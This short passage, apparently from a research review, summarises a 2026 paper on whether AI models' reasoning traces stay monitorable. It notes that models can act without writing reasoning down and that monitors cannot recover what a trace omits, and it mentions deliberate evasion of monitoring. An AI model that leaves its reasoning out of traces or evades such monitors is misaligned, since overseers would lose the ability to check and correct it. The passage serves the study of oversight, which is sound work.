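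Monitoring also depends on models still needing their traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent frontier models can do more without writing anything down, and argues that missing information is an especially serious problem because no monitor can recover what a trace leaves out. Its experiments suggest that developers can train models to write more informative traces, but it is not yet clear whether the improvement survives further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.
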